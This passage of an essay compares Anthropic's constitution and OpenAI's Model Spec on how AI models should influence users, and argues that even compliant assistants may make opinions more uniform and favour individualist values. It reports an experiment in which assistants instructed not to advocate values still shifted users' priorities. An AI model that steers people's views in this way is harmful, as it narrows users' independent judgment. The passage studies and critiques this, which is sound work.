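The two most detailed public statements of how assistants should influence users come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company tries to give its models. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people reason for themselves. It explains that a model that talks with so many people could affect society far more by nudging them than any individual could. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of making people's views more uniform. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but it should not pretend that the evidence is balanced when it isn't.

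OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows from five values, including human agency. Newsroom America explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, such as the likely consequences of an angry email, but the user decides. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if models followed their own idea of what benefits society instead of following instructions, the company would be judging moral questions on everyone's behalf.

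Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

Even a model that followed these documents perfectly could make people more alike. Most of their provisions concern a single conversation, in which the assistant should be honest and let the user decide. But a million people who read the same balanced summary can each decide freely and still make more similar choices than they would have otherwise. A balanced view is still a position, and pulling people toward it reduces the spread of opinion even if the average stays the same.

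Respect for individual autonomy also favors some cultures' values over others. Many people think that a decision about marriage or work belongs partly to their family, and an assistant that keeps asking what *they* want may influence them without recommending anything. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, users came to give more weight to their own interests even though the assistants had instructions, similar to those in these documents, not to advocate any values. The shift was brief and may have had other causes.
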